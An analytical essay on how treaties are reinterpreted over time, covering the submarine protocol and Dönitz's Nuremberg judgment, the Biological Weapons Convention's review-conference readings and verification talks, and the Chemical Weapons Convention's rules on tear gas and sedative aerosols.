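Robertson identifies two justifications that both sides gave for sinking merchant ships without warning. One was reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act meant to respond to an enemy's violation, and the other was that arms, convoys and orders to attack submarines had deprived the ships of their status as merchant vessels. Robertson argues that both justifications assume the protocol was still binding. This is persuasive for Germany and Britain, which argued their case in public. It is weaker for the American order, which the Navy issued too early to be responding to a pattern of Japanese attacks on shipping. Because the order was secret, other parties also had no legal claim to accept or reject.

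### The judgment on Dönitz

Karl Dönitz commanded the German submarine force and, from 1943, the whole navy. The International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg, which the Allies set up to try Germany's leaders, acquitted him of planning aggressive war but convicted him of waging it. He was also charged with war crimes for unrestricted submarine warfare contrary to the 1936 protocol. The judges separately considered attacks on British merchant ships, attacks on neutral ships and the treatment of survivors.

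The Nuremberg tribunal declined to convict Dönitz for his submarine campaign against British armed merchant ships, because Britain had armed the ships, put them in convoys, and ordered them to ram submarines and report sightings, which made them part of the navy's warning network. This finding follows the jurists' note of 1930, since the ships were taking part in hostilities, and does not depend on any general exemption for submarines.

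The judges held, however, that Dönitz had violated the protocol by ordering submarines to sink neutral ships without warning inside the operational zones. Both sides had used such zones in the First World War, and the governments that drafted the texts of 1922, 1930 and 1936 knew this but made no exception for them. Mallison and Mallison object that the drafters' silence could equally mean that they thought the zones lawful. They also argue that the judges ignored how many neutral ships were working for the Allies, often in the same convoys as British ones. The tribunal has the better argument on the text, because Article 22 prohibits sinkings in general terms and then names two exceptions, so a third, unwritten exception for whole areas of ocean is unlikely. The objection about convoys is stronger, but it would justify attacking only those ships, not every ship in the zone.

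The dispute over survivors centred on the *Laconia*, a British troop ship that the submarine U-156 sank in the South Atlantic on 12 September 1942. When the submarine's captain, Hartenstein, learned that 1,800 Italian prisoners were on board, he radioed for help in plain language and promised not to attack rescuers. Dönitz sent other submarines to assist. On 16 September an American bomber from Ascension Island found U-156 towing lifeboats and displaying a red cross, and attacked it on orders from its base. The next day Dönitz forbade all rescue attempts, including righting capsized boats and handing over food and water, on the grounds that "rescue runs counter to the rudimentary demands of warfare". His order allowed the rescue only of captains, chief engineers and survivors with useful information.

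Accounts of the verdict on this point differ because Dönitz faced two accusations. The prosecution alleged that the order was a disguised instruction to kill survivors. The judges did not find this proved, although they thought the order's ambiguous wording deserved the strongest censure. Mallison and Mallison report this finding as an acquittal on the rescue charge. But the judges convicted Dönitz of failing to carry out the protocol's rules on warning and rescue, as Robertson records. The defence had argued that aircraft made rescue too dangerous. The judges replied that the protocol was explicit, and that a commander who could not rescue a merchant crew had to let the ship pass, which was in effect the rule that the 1922 draft had spelled out.

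The tribunal nevertheless refused to base any part of Dönitz's sentence on these breaches. It cited the Skagerrak announcement and written answers from Admiral Nimitz, the wartime commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who confirmed that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. Dönitz received ten years in prison, and Mallison and Mallison conclude that the sentence rested only on his conviction for waging aggressive war.

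The defence wanted Nimitz's evidence to show more than that the Allies had done the same. Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz* quotes its lawyer, who hoped to show that the US Navy "in practice interpreted the London Agreement in exactly the same way" as the Germans. This was an argument from subsequent practice, an idea the Vienna Convention put into a treaty two decades later. If the argument had fully succeeded, the judges would have found no breach, but they found breaches and declined to punish them.

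American naval lawyers drew opposite conclusions from this outcome. Alex Kerr wrote in 1955 that the protocol was "defunct". A year later Robertson argued that the judges had left the rule intact and had only reduced the sentence because of mitigating circumstances. Robertson's reading fits the judgment better, because the judges could not have convicted Dönitz under a rule they thought had lapsed. But the rule had much less practical force, since no navy could now expect its officers to be punished for breaking it.

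The trial of Heinz Eck, another submarine captain, shows how far prosecutors had narrowed their demands. In March 1944 Eck's crew sank the Greek steamer *Peleus* and spent about five hours firing at the survivors and wreckage. British prosecutors told the court they were accusing him only of killing the survivors, not of sinking a merchant ship without warning. The court sentenced Eck and two of his officers to death.

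### The rule in later manuals

After the war, governments restated the rule mainly in military manuals. The US Navy's 1955 manual treated the protocol as customary law but listed six circumstances in which warships, submarines and aircraft could destroy enemy merchant ships. These included sailing in an enemy convoy, helping the enemy's intelligence system and carrying weapons for offensive use. Robert Tucker, who wrote the manual, said these exceptions existed because merchant ships had become part of the war effort. He rejected the argument that submarines deserved more freedom because they could not follow the old procedure.

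The Navy's 1987 *Commander's Handbook* went further and made any armed merchant ship a target, because the Navy considered it impossible to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A submarine could also sink a merchant ship without first providing for its crew if the enemy had integrated its merchant fleet into its "war-fighting/war-sustaining effort" and providing for the crew would put the submarine in imminent danger or defeat its mission. For a submarine, it would nearly always do one or the other. The handbook had a similar provision for surface ships, and Robertson concluded that under it the protocol would restrain them only when the merchant ship was defenceless and sinking it brought no clear military advantage.

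International experts took a narrower view in the 1994 *San Remo Manual*, which restates the law of naval warfare but is not a treaty. Under the manual, an attacker may target an enemy merchant ship only if the ship makes an effective contribution to military action and sinking it offers a definite military advantage. A ship can make such a contribution by sailing in a convoy, refusing to stop or carrying arms that could damage a warship. Otherwise the attacker may capture the ship but may destroy it only after providing for the safety of those on board. The manual repeats the 1936 clause on lifeboats, applies the same rules to submarines and surface ships, and has no exception for a submarine that would endanger itself by complying. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual launching the drafting phase of the project* reports that a group of experts began updating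 the manual in 2019.

Lawyers still cite the rule. On 4 March 2026 an American submarine torpedoed the Iranian frigate *IRIS Dena* off Sri Lanka. Kraska (2026), in *The US Submarine Attack on the IRIS Dena Complied with the Law*, defended the attack by noting that the protocol protects merchant ships, not warships, and treated the protocol as current law. The protocol did not restrict the United States in this case, because the target was a warship. The other three ships that Kraska lists as hit by submarines since 1945 were also warships. The main conflict in which both sides attacked trade was the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s. Iraqi aircraft fired missiles at large radar contacts near the Iranian coast and could not search the ships first.

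A separate rescue duty, older than the protocol, begins only after an attack. A 1907 Hague convention, which Mallison and Mallison quote, required both sides to look for the shipwrecked after each engagement "so far as military interests permit". Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention of 1949 strengthened the duty, requiring the parties to a conflict to take "all possible measures" without delay, and the convention protects merchant seamen as well as naval crews. According to Just Security's *Sinking Iran's Frigate IRIS Dena and the Law of Naval Warfare* (2026), the current US handbook excuses a submarine from the search if it would face undue additional hazard or fail in its mission, but the submarine must then pass on the survivors' location at the first opportunity. Danger to the submarine is thus an accepted limit on the duty to search. It did not excuse Dönitz under the protocol,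 which makes the crew's safety a condition of sinking the ship at all.

### Crootof's argument from custom

*Change Without Consent* (Crootof, 2016) lists the 1930 submarine rule among several treaty provisions that are hard to reconcile with what states later did. Crootof argues that other states accepted this conduct instead of condemning it, and that customary law can modify the terms of an earlier treaty. This argument goes beyond the International Law Commission's cautious position on modification, because it would allow a new custom to bind a treaty party that never agreed to the change.

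The case for letting new custom change a treaty is that the other ways are difficult, because amendment, replacement by a new treaty and reinterpretation all largely depend on the consent of every party. Crootof adds a point about incentives. A government that relies on new custom has to persuade other states to join the practice and accept it as law, whereas it can act alone if it stretches the treaty's words to cover its own conduct.

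One objection is that states agreed to a written text and did not consent to lose its protection because others ignored it. A small country whose sailors crewed neutral ships in 1940 had good reason to want the 1936 rule unchanged. Another objection is that the law becomes uncertain. If custom had changed the protocol, nobody could say whether the change took effect in October 1939, in December 1941 or after the war, and a criminal court trying a submarine commander needs to know the date. Custom may also reward violations. Meyer's *How Different Are Treaties and Modern Customary International Law?* quotes Anthony D'Amato's view that custom can change only by "giving legal effect to departures" from earlier norms. On that view, the navies that broke the submarine rule would have made the new one.

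The submarine case gives Crootof's theory less support than its place in the article suggests, because much of the change can be explained as interpretation. Mallison and Mallison show that Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States all treated merchant ships that took part in the war effort as legitimate targets, and that no party disputed the jurists' 1930 note. On this account, Article 22 never protected such ships, so there was no protection for custom to modify. The weakness of this account is that the category is very broad, since almost any cargo helps a country at war.

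The sinking of neutral ships in operational zones cannot be explained this way, and custom does not justify it either. The judges at Nuremberg held it unlawful, and states that defended it as reprisal were admitting that it needed an excuse. That leaves the 1987 American exception for submarines in danger, which contradicts the protocol's text and so needs a theory like Crootof's. The *Commander's Handbook* described its submarine rules as a synthesis of the protocol and "the customary practice of belligerents". But the US Navy wrote the exception by itself, without the consensus-building that Crootof expects of such claims, and the San Remo experts left it out. Robertson accordingly calls the 1987 formulation a "claim" that other states may accept or reject.

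Crootof later wrote specifically about treaties and new technologies in *Jurisprudential space junk*, whose title compares outdated treaties to debris that stays in orbit after a satellite stops working. The 1936 protocol fits the comparison only partly. Submarines made its procedure of stopping and searching ships impractical, and no state has joined since Tonga and Fiji confirmed in the early 1970s that they were still bound. But no party has renounced it, and the Nuremberg judges convicted Dönitz under it after the main navies had spent years ignoring it.

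## Biological weapons and the review conferences

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, gives its parties a regular occasion to agree on how to read it, which the 1936 submarine protocol did not. The parties have held a review conference roughly every five years since 1980, and most of these have ended with a consensus declaration on how the parties understand each article. Negotiators finished the treaty before anyone could move genes between organisms, but the parties now apply it to viruses built from synthetic DNA without having amended the text. However, they have never agreed on a way to verify compliance.

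### A ban defined by purpose

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of bacteriological weapons in war but left states free to make and store them, and many parties reserved the right to retaliate in kind. The 1972 Convention bans the weapons themselves. Under Article I, the parties agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. The ban also covers weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes.

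Lawyers call this a general purpose criterion. The ban depends on why someone makes or holds an agent, not on a list of forbidden organisms. A laboratory may grow the bacterium that causes anthrax to test a vaccine. If it grows tonnes of the bacterium and prepares the spores for spraying from the air, it breaks the Convention, because no peaceful purpose explains that product or that quantity. *The INTENT Framework*, a 2025 paper by Bijl, Cürük and Ding on how to apply the definition, calls it "resilient and future-proof".

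Compliance with the purpose test is hard to check, because a flask of anthrax bacteria looks the same whatever its owner plans to do with it. By contrast, anyone with a scale can check whether a bullet falls under the 400-gram limit of 1868.

### What the parties recorded about Article I

Article XII requires each review to take account of "any new scientific and technological developments" relevant to the Convention. *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2021) lists "additional understandings and agreements" among the purposes of the conferences. The parties recorded the following on Article I.

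| Conference | Shared reading of Article I |
| --- | --- |
| 1980 | It is comprehensive enough to cover recent scientific developments. |
| 1986 | It applies to genetic engineering and biotechnology, and to toxins of every kind, including synthetic versions. |
| 1991 | It covers agents that people have altered as well as those they have created. Open-air experiments with harmful pathogens are inconsistent with it unless they have a peaceful justification. |
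| 1996 | It applies to molecular biology and to the results of genome studies. Hostile use of biological agents is "effectively a violation". |
| 2001–02 | No declaration. |
| 2006 | It covers the components of agents, and agents that harm animals or plants as well as people. It applies to developments in every relevant field of science. |
| 2011 and 2016 | The parties largely repeated the 2006 reading. |
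| 2022 | No declaration. |

By 1986 companies were selling insulin made by genetically altered bacteria, and governments worried that the same methods could make a disease harder to treat. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention already covered agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so the parties did not have to broaden its meaning to include engineered organisms. The declaration they adopted at that year's review conference still ruled out the argument that the drafters had meant only organisms found in nature.

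Synthetic biology raised the harder question of whether the treaty covered fragments of DNA, which are not themselves microbes. In 2002 American researchers reported building a working poliovirus from chemically made DNA, using its published genetic sequence. A government might have claimed that it could stockpile such fragments. The 2006 declaration, reprinted in the Seventh Review Conference's *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011), addressed this by adding the words "as well as their components". The parties also stopped naming techniques one by one and applied Article I to every advance in the life sciences, and to advances in any other science that bears on the treaty.

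That reading is broad enough to cover some uses of AI. In August 2026 Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs a working group on the Convention, drew delegates' attention to reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, according to Richard Guthrie's daily reports from Geneva, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026). Bijl and colleagues argue that an AI-designed pathogen is still a biological agent, so the purpose test applies to it as it does to any other. Article I covers what people make with the design software but probably not the software itself, because the software is not an agent and developers do not normally build it as equipment for delivering one.

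The 2006 declaration mentions humans, animals and plants, but not microbes that might attack materiel such as fuel or rubber. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026), a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute, includes threats to materiel among those that the parties need to address. Article I sets no limit on the target, so a later conference could clarify the wording by adding these microbes, in the same way as the parties added components.

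### Use, and the amendment that nobody needed

The 1996 reading of Article I as banning use had the greatest legal effect. The article's list of forbidden acts does not include use, and Iran proposed adding it to the article and to the Convention's title. An amendment takes effect once a majority of the parties have accepted it, and then only for those that have, according to a summary of the treaty by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit. Any government that had not accepted Iran's amendment could have argued that use was still lawful for it, since the others had thought it necessary to add the word.

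Iran's proposal never gathered enough support, but the parties recorded that hostile use "in any way and under any circumstances" violates Article I. A state cannot use an agent without first acquiring or keeping it, and Article I forbids both. The parties were therefore interpreting the Convention, not modifying it, and their interpretation applied to all of them at once without a vote in any parliament. It also left no room for the old reservations to the Geneva Protocol. In 2006 the parties noted that a claimed right to retaliate with biological weapons was "totally incompatible" with the Convention.

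The International Law Commission treats these declarations as an example of subsequent agreements. It cites a definition from the Convention's secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, under which an additional understanding either explains a provision's meaning and scope or gives guidance on carrying it out. Statements about meaning clearly qualify as subsequent agreements, because the parties adopt them by consensus and take a position in them on what the treaty covers. Every reading in the table qualifies, even the one on open-air experiments, which the parties introduced with the weaker verb "notes". Dozens of parties miss each conference, but they can read the declarations, and their lack of objection over decades supports the shared reading.

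Guidance from the review conferences is weaker evidence of what the convention means. In 2006 the parties called on governments to withdraw their reservations to the Geneva Protocol, but this request did not settle any question of meaning. The same is largely true of the annual reports on matters such as laboratories and disease outbreaks, which the parties agreed to exchange in 1986 and expanded in 1991. When the parties observed in 2006 that only a limited number of governments sent these reports, they urged more to take part and did not accuse anyone of a breach.

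### The Soviet programme and the failed protocol

The Soviet Union was one of the Convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records, while running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the programme was inside Biopreparat, which officials passed off as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. American diplomats raised the outbreak during the first review conference in 1980, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1986 Soviet delegates joined the consensus that Article I applied to genetic engineering, while Soviet scientists were using it to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

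This conduct did not change what Article I means, although the agreed reading did not stop the work. A secret programme is not subsequent practice, because other parties cannot accept a practice that is hidden from them. Soviet officials also never claimed that the Convention allowed what Biopreparat was doing. They denied the facts instead, which implied that the rule applied.

The parties tried to add inspections. Government experts studied possible methods in the early 1990s, and in 1994 a special conference set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. By 2001 the group's chair had a draft that would have required governments to declare relevant facilities, accept visits and allow investigations by a new international organisation. The United States rejected the draft that July, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and company secrets.

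The group worked by consensus, so one refusal ended the talks. Several delegates wanted to continue, and CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States* (2025) points out that they could have done so without the consensus rule. But the protocol would then have lacked the United States, which had the largest biotechnology industry. American doubts about detection were reasonable, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment. But those doubts justified improving the protocol as much as abandoning it, and Washington offered no alternative treaty text.

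The dispute continued at the Fifth Review Conference. In its last hours, in December 2001, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. Delegates had already drafted most of a declaration, but they suspended the conference for a year, and when they returned they agreed only on a programme of annual meetings. The 2022 conference, held nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, also ended without an article-by-article declaration.

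A missing declaration does not cancel the earlier ones. According to the International Law Commission, a shared interpretation lasts until the parties replace it, and nobody should lightly assume that they have, because states do not usually change their reading of a treaty for short-term reasons. The 2016 text therefore still stands, but the parties lose the chance to address anything new. By the next conference, in 2027, eleven years will have passed since they last recorded a common reading of Article I.

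### The working group and its science body

The 2022 conference agreed to set up a working group to recommend ways of strengthening the Convention. The group is open to all parties and must decide by consensus. Its mandate covers seven subjects, including verification and scientific advice, and allows for "possible legally-binding measures". The conference urged it to finish by the end of 2025.

The working group's *Draft final report* (2025), which its chair circulated that October, would postpone verification again. It recommends another working group to consider mandatory declarations, on-site and remote checks, and investigations of alleged breaches. That group would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032, more than thirty years after the first protocol failed.

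The draft is more concrete on science, and would create a Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism with two standing bodies. Every party could nominate one expert to a review group, which would survey assigned topics each year. A committee of up to 25 independent experts would then turn the survey into findings and recommendations for the parties. Temporary groups of up to 15 people could study narrow technical questions. The Implementation Support Unit would grow from four staff to seven. Until now, the parties have relied for scientific advice mostly on papers that individual governments choose to submit.

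The new body would only advise. If it reported that a new technique raised doubts about Article I, the parties would still have to agree on an answer at a conference. They would also choose its broad themes by consensus, so a single government could keep an awkward subject off the agenda. But its reports could record minority views, so one dissenting expert could not suppress a finding.

Delegates have not yet adopted any of this. A session in December 2025 ended with about half of the text agreed, and CBW Events complains that Iran repeatedly reopened points without support from any other delegation. A session in February 2026 made modest progress. By the end of August, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). This figure overstates their progress, because agreement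 on each paragraph is provisional and binds nobody unless the parties adopt the whole report.

The remaining disputes are political. Delegations disagree about whether the new bodies must also decide everything by consensus, and about what the annual meetings of the parties may do. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies trade as the most contested subject. Some governments want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful purposes, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that could help a weapons programme. Iran and Russia have raised the most objections, but the United States has also questioned the words "legally-binding" and resisted letting donors outside the Convention fund cooperation projects. Iranian and American delegates both asked for more time on one proposal.

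The August session also provided a small example of how the parties interpret their own declarations. In 2011 and 2016 they had encouraged governments to report "at least biannually" on scientific cooperation, which in English can mean twice a year or every two years. Delegates compared the versions in the other five official languages, which all meant every two years. Governments had also reported every two years since then, and the delegates settled on wording to match.

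Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The tenth and last session opened on 7 December 2026 with five working days to finish the report. Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a video message that the Convention still had no permanent body to assess science and no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

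### When nobody can check

Bijl and colleagues accept the definition and see its weakness in the difficulty of proving a violation. One of their examples also shows a gap in the agreed interpretations. Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest, the insect *Thrips palmi*, from an aircraft in 1996. In the meetings that followed, governments disagreed about whether the Convention covers insects, and Denmark and the Netherlands said that it does not. No declaration had dealt with the point, so the parties were arguing about the law as well as the facts. A consultative meeting in 1997 reached no definite conclusion on the accusation.

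In 2022 Russia alleged that the United States was supporting biological weapons work in Ukraine. Other governments rejected the claim as disinformation, but nobody disputed what Article I of the Convention forbids. Russia became the first party to use its right under the Convention to complain to the UN Security Council, where only China joined it in voting for an investigation. Because the parties agreed on the definition, they were disputing only the facts. The Convention has no independent body to establish those facts, so the accusation could serve as propaganda whether or not it was true.

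To avoid having to prove intent, Bijl and colleagues propose judging facilities by what inspectors can observe. Their INTENT framework has four indicators:

- technical risk, such as holding dangerous agents without a justification;
- executive oversight, which includes safety committees and staff training;
- negligence, such as missing safety plans or poor vetting of staff;
- transparency, which includes openness to audits and peer review.

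Inspectors would grade a facility from Tier 1 (good) to Tier 4 (worst) on each indicator and average the results. An overall grade of Tier 4 could justify a formal investigation. According to the paper, governments might tolerate a graded score because it is less of an accusation than a finding of non-compliance.

Averaging the grades weakens the scheme against the programmes that matter most. A disciplined secret laboratory might earn Tier 1 for oversight and negligence, because its committees, training and vetting would look excellent, and Tier 4 for technical risk and transparency. Its average of 2.5 would fall between the tiers for inconsistent safety practices and clear violations. A careless but innocent university laboratory could easily score worse. The framework would be more useful if a very bad grade on technical risk or transparency were enough to start an inquiry. It also needs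 auditors and access to sites, and the paper acknowledges that the Convention provides neither.

Shared readings of the treaty still have some effect without inspections. A government can no longer defend its new technique by saying that the treaty doesn't cover it, so it has to hide the work or lie about it. This makes a programme harder to staff and more damaging if someone defects. Shared readings also support national criminal law, which can be enforced through searches and questioning. American law, for example, makes it a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that a peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify, and prosecutors applying that test can search a laboratory and question its staff.

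Guthrie goes further and credits the Convention with a major part in preventing the spread of biological weapons over the past half-century. The claim is plausible but hard to test, because many armed forces also doubted the value of weapons that could infect their own troops. Biopreparat shows that a government willing to lie could ignore the norm for about twenty years.

The 1996 reading on use has the best prospect of enforcement, because an attack leaves patients and samples behind. Under guidelines that the General Assembly endorsed in 1990, the UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate reported use of biological weapons, but the experts need the consent of the state they want to enter. Some delegates in Geneva have begun to ask privately whether to build on those investigations under the 1925 Geneva Protocol if the working group fails. That would help identify an attacker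 but would not uncover an unused stockpile.

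## Tear gas, sedatives and the ban on chemical weapons

If the talks on biological weapons fail, some delegates may fall back on the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases". This clearly covered phosgene and mustard gas, the best-known poison gases of the First World War, but governments argued for more than sixty years over whether "other gases" included tear gas, which police fire at their own citizens and which rarely kills. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 settled most of that argument with new wording, but left a gap for police use of stronger chemicals. In 2021, a group of states tried to close the gap with a vote that passed despite Russia's opposition.

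### What "other gases" meant

The drafters of the Protocol borrowed the phrase from an article of the 1922 Washington treaty, which also contained the first submarine rules and never took effect. Jean Pascal Zanders, in a chapter of Lele's *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025), recounts that delegates met in Geneva in May 1925 to write a treaty on the arms trade. Theodore Burton, an American congressman, asked them to ban exports of poison gas as well. Military experts replied that such a ban had little value unless states also gave up using gas, because countries with a chemical industry could still make their own. Burton then proposed a ban on use, modelled on the Washington article.

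The French delegate had asked the experts to define, if possible, which gases armies could not use and which also had peaceful uses, but the Protocol contains no such definition. Its French and English texts also differ slightly. The French bans "similaires" (similar) gases, which leaves room to question whether tear gas is similar to phosgene, while the English bans "other" gases, with no obvious limit.

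In 1930 Britain told a League of Nations disarmament commission that it read the English text of the Protocol as banning tear gas. France and several other parties agreed. Hugh Gibson, the American delegate, objected that governments would hesitate to give up using against an enemy a gas they used on their own people in peacetime. The United States had signed the Protocol but would not ratify it for another 45 years, so Gibson was not speaking for a party. Even so, many parties had said nothing, and the exchange was too incomplete to count as a subsequent agreement.

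### Vietnam, and the vote of 1969

In 1965 the public learned that American and South Vietnamese forces were using tear gas, and US officials defended it as a humane way to deal with fighters who hid among civilians. But troops soon fired CS, a newer and more powerful irritant, into tunnels and bunkers to drive the occupants out, often into gunfire or bombs. Aircraft also sprayed herbicides such as Agent Orange to strip forests and destroy crops. The US government argued that the Protocol did not cover chemicals that police and farmers used at home. In a 1969 White House memo, Lord, an aide who followed the UN debates, called tear gas and herbicides the "stickiest problem" for the American ambassador to the UN.

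That December the UN General Assembly rejected the American reading. Its resolution, *Question of chemical and bacteriological (biological) weapons* (1969), declared that using chemical agents in international conflicts for their "direct toxic effects on man, animals or plants" was contrary to international law, as embodied in the Protocol. This wording covers tear gas and herbicides. Eighty states voted for the resolution, 36 abstained and three voted against: the United States, Australia, which had troops in Vietnam, and Portugal, which was fighting wars in its African colonies. Every member of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact with a UN seat voted in favour, and no NATO member did.

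The resolution was not a subsequent agreement on the Protocol, because Australia and Portugal, both parties, voted against it. Britain and France, which had both supported the broad reading in 1930, abstained. The vote shows what eighty governments thought the law was, though some of them had an obvious interest in embarrassing the United States.

Britain then withdrew part of its 1930 statement. On 2 February 1970 the Foreign Secretary, Michael Stewart, told Parliament that the old position still held for the tear gases of 1930, but that the government considered CS outside the Protocol because it was less toxic and did significant harm only in wholly exceptional circumstances. Britain had unilaterally reinterpreted the treaty because of a new product. The claim about toxicity had some basis, but the 1930 statement had relied on the word "other", not on how dangerous tear gas was. Police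 had begun firing CS in Northern Ireland the previous summer, which put Britain in the position that Gibson had described.

The United States ratified the Protocol in 1975 without accepting the broad reading. In an executive order that April, President Ford renounced the first use of herbicides in war, except to clear vegetation in and around American bases. He also renounced the first use of riot control agents, the legal term for tear gas and similar irritants, except "in defensive military modes to save lives". The order's examples included controlling rioting prisoners of war and rescuing downed aircrews, and the President had to approve any such use in advance. The order ended most of the ways American forces had used these chemicals in Vietnam, but only as national policy, so a later president could have reversed it without, on the American view, breaking the Protocol.

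### What the 1993 Convention settled

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), is in The Hague. The treaty bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons, and defines them by a general purpose criterion like that of the Biological Weapons Convention.

Article I(5) of the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges each party "not to use riot control agents as a method of warfare". Article II(7) defines these agents as chemicals not listed in the treaty's schedules that quickly cause irritation or disabling effects which disappear soon after exposure ends. Police may therefore keep and use CS, a tear gas, but an army may not fire it into a trench to force the enemy out. A mild gas can make lethal weapons more effective, as it did in Vietnam. Soldiers under attack also cannot easily tell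 it from a nerve agent, so they may respond with deadlier weapons.

The compromise left some room for disagreement. The Convention does not define "method of warfare", and in 1997 the US Senate made its consent conditional on keeping Ford's order in force. Herbicides appear only in the preamble, which recognizes that other agreements and principles of law prohibit their use as a method of warfare. A state that had never accepted such a prohibition could argue that the preamble did not create one.

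The larger gap concerned police use of chemicals. Article II(9) lists "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes" among the purposes that the treaty does not prohibit. The word "including" suggests that law enforcement covers more than riot control, and some governments concluded that police could use chemicals stronger than tear gas. Others answered that Article II(1) still requires the "types and quantities" of a chemical to fit the permitted purpose, a requirement that a dangerous sedative might never meet.

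### The Moscow theatre and the 2021 decision

On 23 October 2002 Chechen gunmen took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Three days later Russian special forces released a sedative aerosol through the ventilation system, stormed the building and killed the gunmen. About 130 hostages died, nearly all from the effects of the gas. Russia's health minister said the gas was based on fentanyl, a powerful opioid. British government chemists later found two related drugs, carfentanil and remifentanil, in samples from survivors.

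Few governments protested when Russia used a sedative aerosol to end the 2002 Moscow theater siege. Their silence is poor evidence that they accepted a right to use such aerosols, since Russia had disclosed little about the chemical and foreign leaders did not want to criticize a hostage rescue. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision to use the gas but found that Russia had violated the right to life by poorly planning the rescue and medical care. The court was applying the European Convention on Human Rights, so its ruling did not settle what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

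The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board made the argument that eventually persuaded a majority. Tear gas irritates the eyes and airways, whereas opioids act on the central nervous system and can stop a person breathing. An anaesthetist can give one patient a measured dose and watch their breathing, but an aerosol spreads unevenly through a room and people react to it differently. Police who want to stop armed men also need it to work quickly, and a concentration high enough to knock everyone out fast will probably kill some of them. The board concluded that these chemicals do not meet the treaty's definition of a riot control agent.

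After years of discussion, Australia, Switzerland and the United States brought the matter to the annual conference of the Convention's members. Their proposal had 52 co-sponsors (OPCW, 2021). The Swiss delegation regretted that consensus did not seem possible and asked for a roll-call vote (Switzerland, 2022). The proposal passed on 1 December 2021 by 85 votes to 10.

The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) states that aerosolised use of these chemicals "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The decision does not address other permitted uses of the chemicals, such as medicine. It ties the understanding to the current state of science and calls for the advisory board to keep reviewing the subject. Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents* quotes the US State Department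 as saying that countries could no longer disguise work on an offensive capability as law enforcement.

Russia voted against the decision. Its envoy, Alexander Shulgin, told reporters that the decision contradicted the Convention and did not specify which chemicals it covered, according to the Russian news agency TASS. He put the number of such substances at about 10,000, with uses in fields including farming and medicine. The second complaint is weak because the decision restricts one way of using the chemicals for one purpose, which does not threaten drug makers or farmers, and the Convention never depended on a complete list of poisons.

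The 2021 decision could not have passed as an amendment to the Convention's main text, which needs a majority of all the parties and no vote against. Only 85 of the 193 parties voted for it, and ten voted no. The sponsors could still deny that the decision contradicts the treaty. They could say they were interpreting the words "types and quantities", since a sedative that nobody can dose safely in the air is the wrong type of chemical for police work. This reading is reasonable, and the Convention lets its conference decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of those voting when consensus fails. But even with a valid procedure, the decision is not a subsequent agreement, because ten parties voted against it. It can still count under Article 32 of the Vienna Convention as evidence of how a large group of parties reads the text.

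Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* therefore warns that the ten opponents may not feel bound. One of them, Russia, is the only country known to have used such an aerosol on a large crowd.

### Adding Novichoks to the schedules

The Convention also has an easier way to change part of its text, an annex that sorts certain chemicals into three schedules. The schedules determine what states must declare and what inspectors may check. Schedule 1 is the strictest and contains agents such as sarin that have little or no peaceful use. A poison missing from the schedules is still illegal as a weapon under the general purpose criterion, but a state need not declare a laboratory that makes it.

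Parties can change the schedules by a simplified procedure if the change is technical or administrative:

- A party sends its proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who evaluates it within 60 days.
- The Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, makes a recommendation to all the parties within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
- If the Council recommends the change and no party objects within another 90 days, it passes without a vote and without ratification.
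- If any party objects, the next annual conference decides.
- An approved change normally binds every party 180 days after the Director-General announces it.

The Convention's schedules did not change in its first two decades. In March 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States then proposed adding two groups of Novichoks to Schedule 1, and Russia made its own proposal. The procedure for changing the schedules without a vote failed, and the proposals went to the conference, which adopted both by consensus on 27 November 2019. The changes took effect in June 2020.

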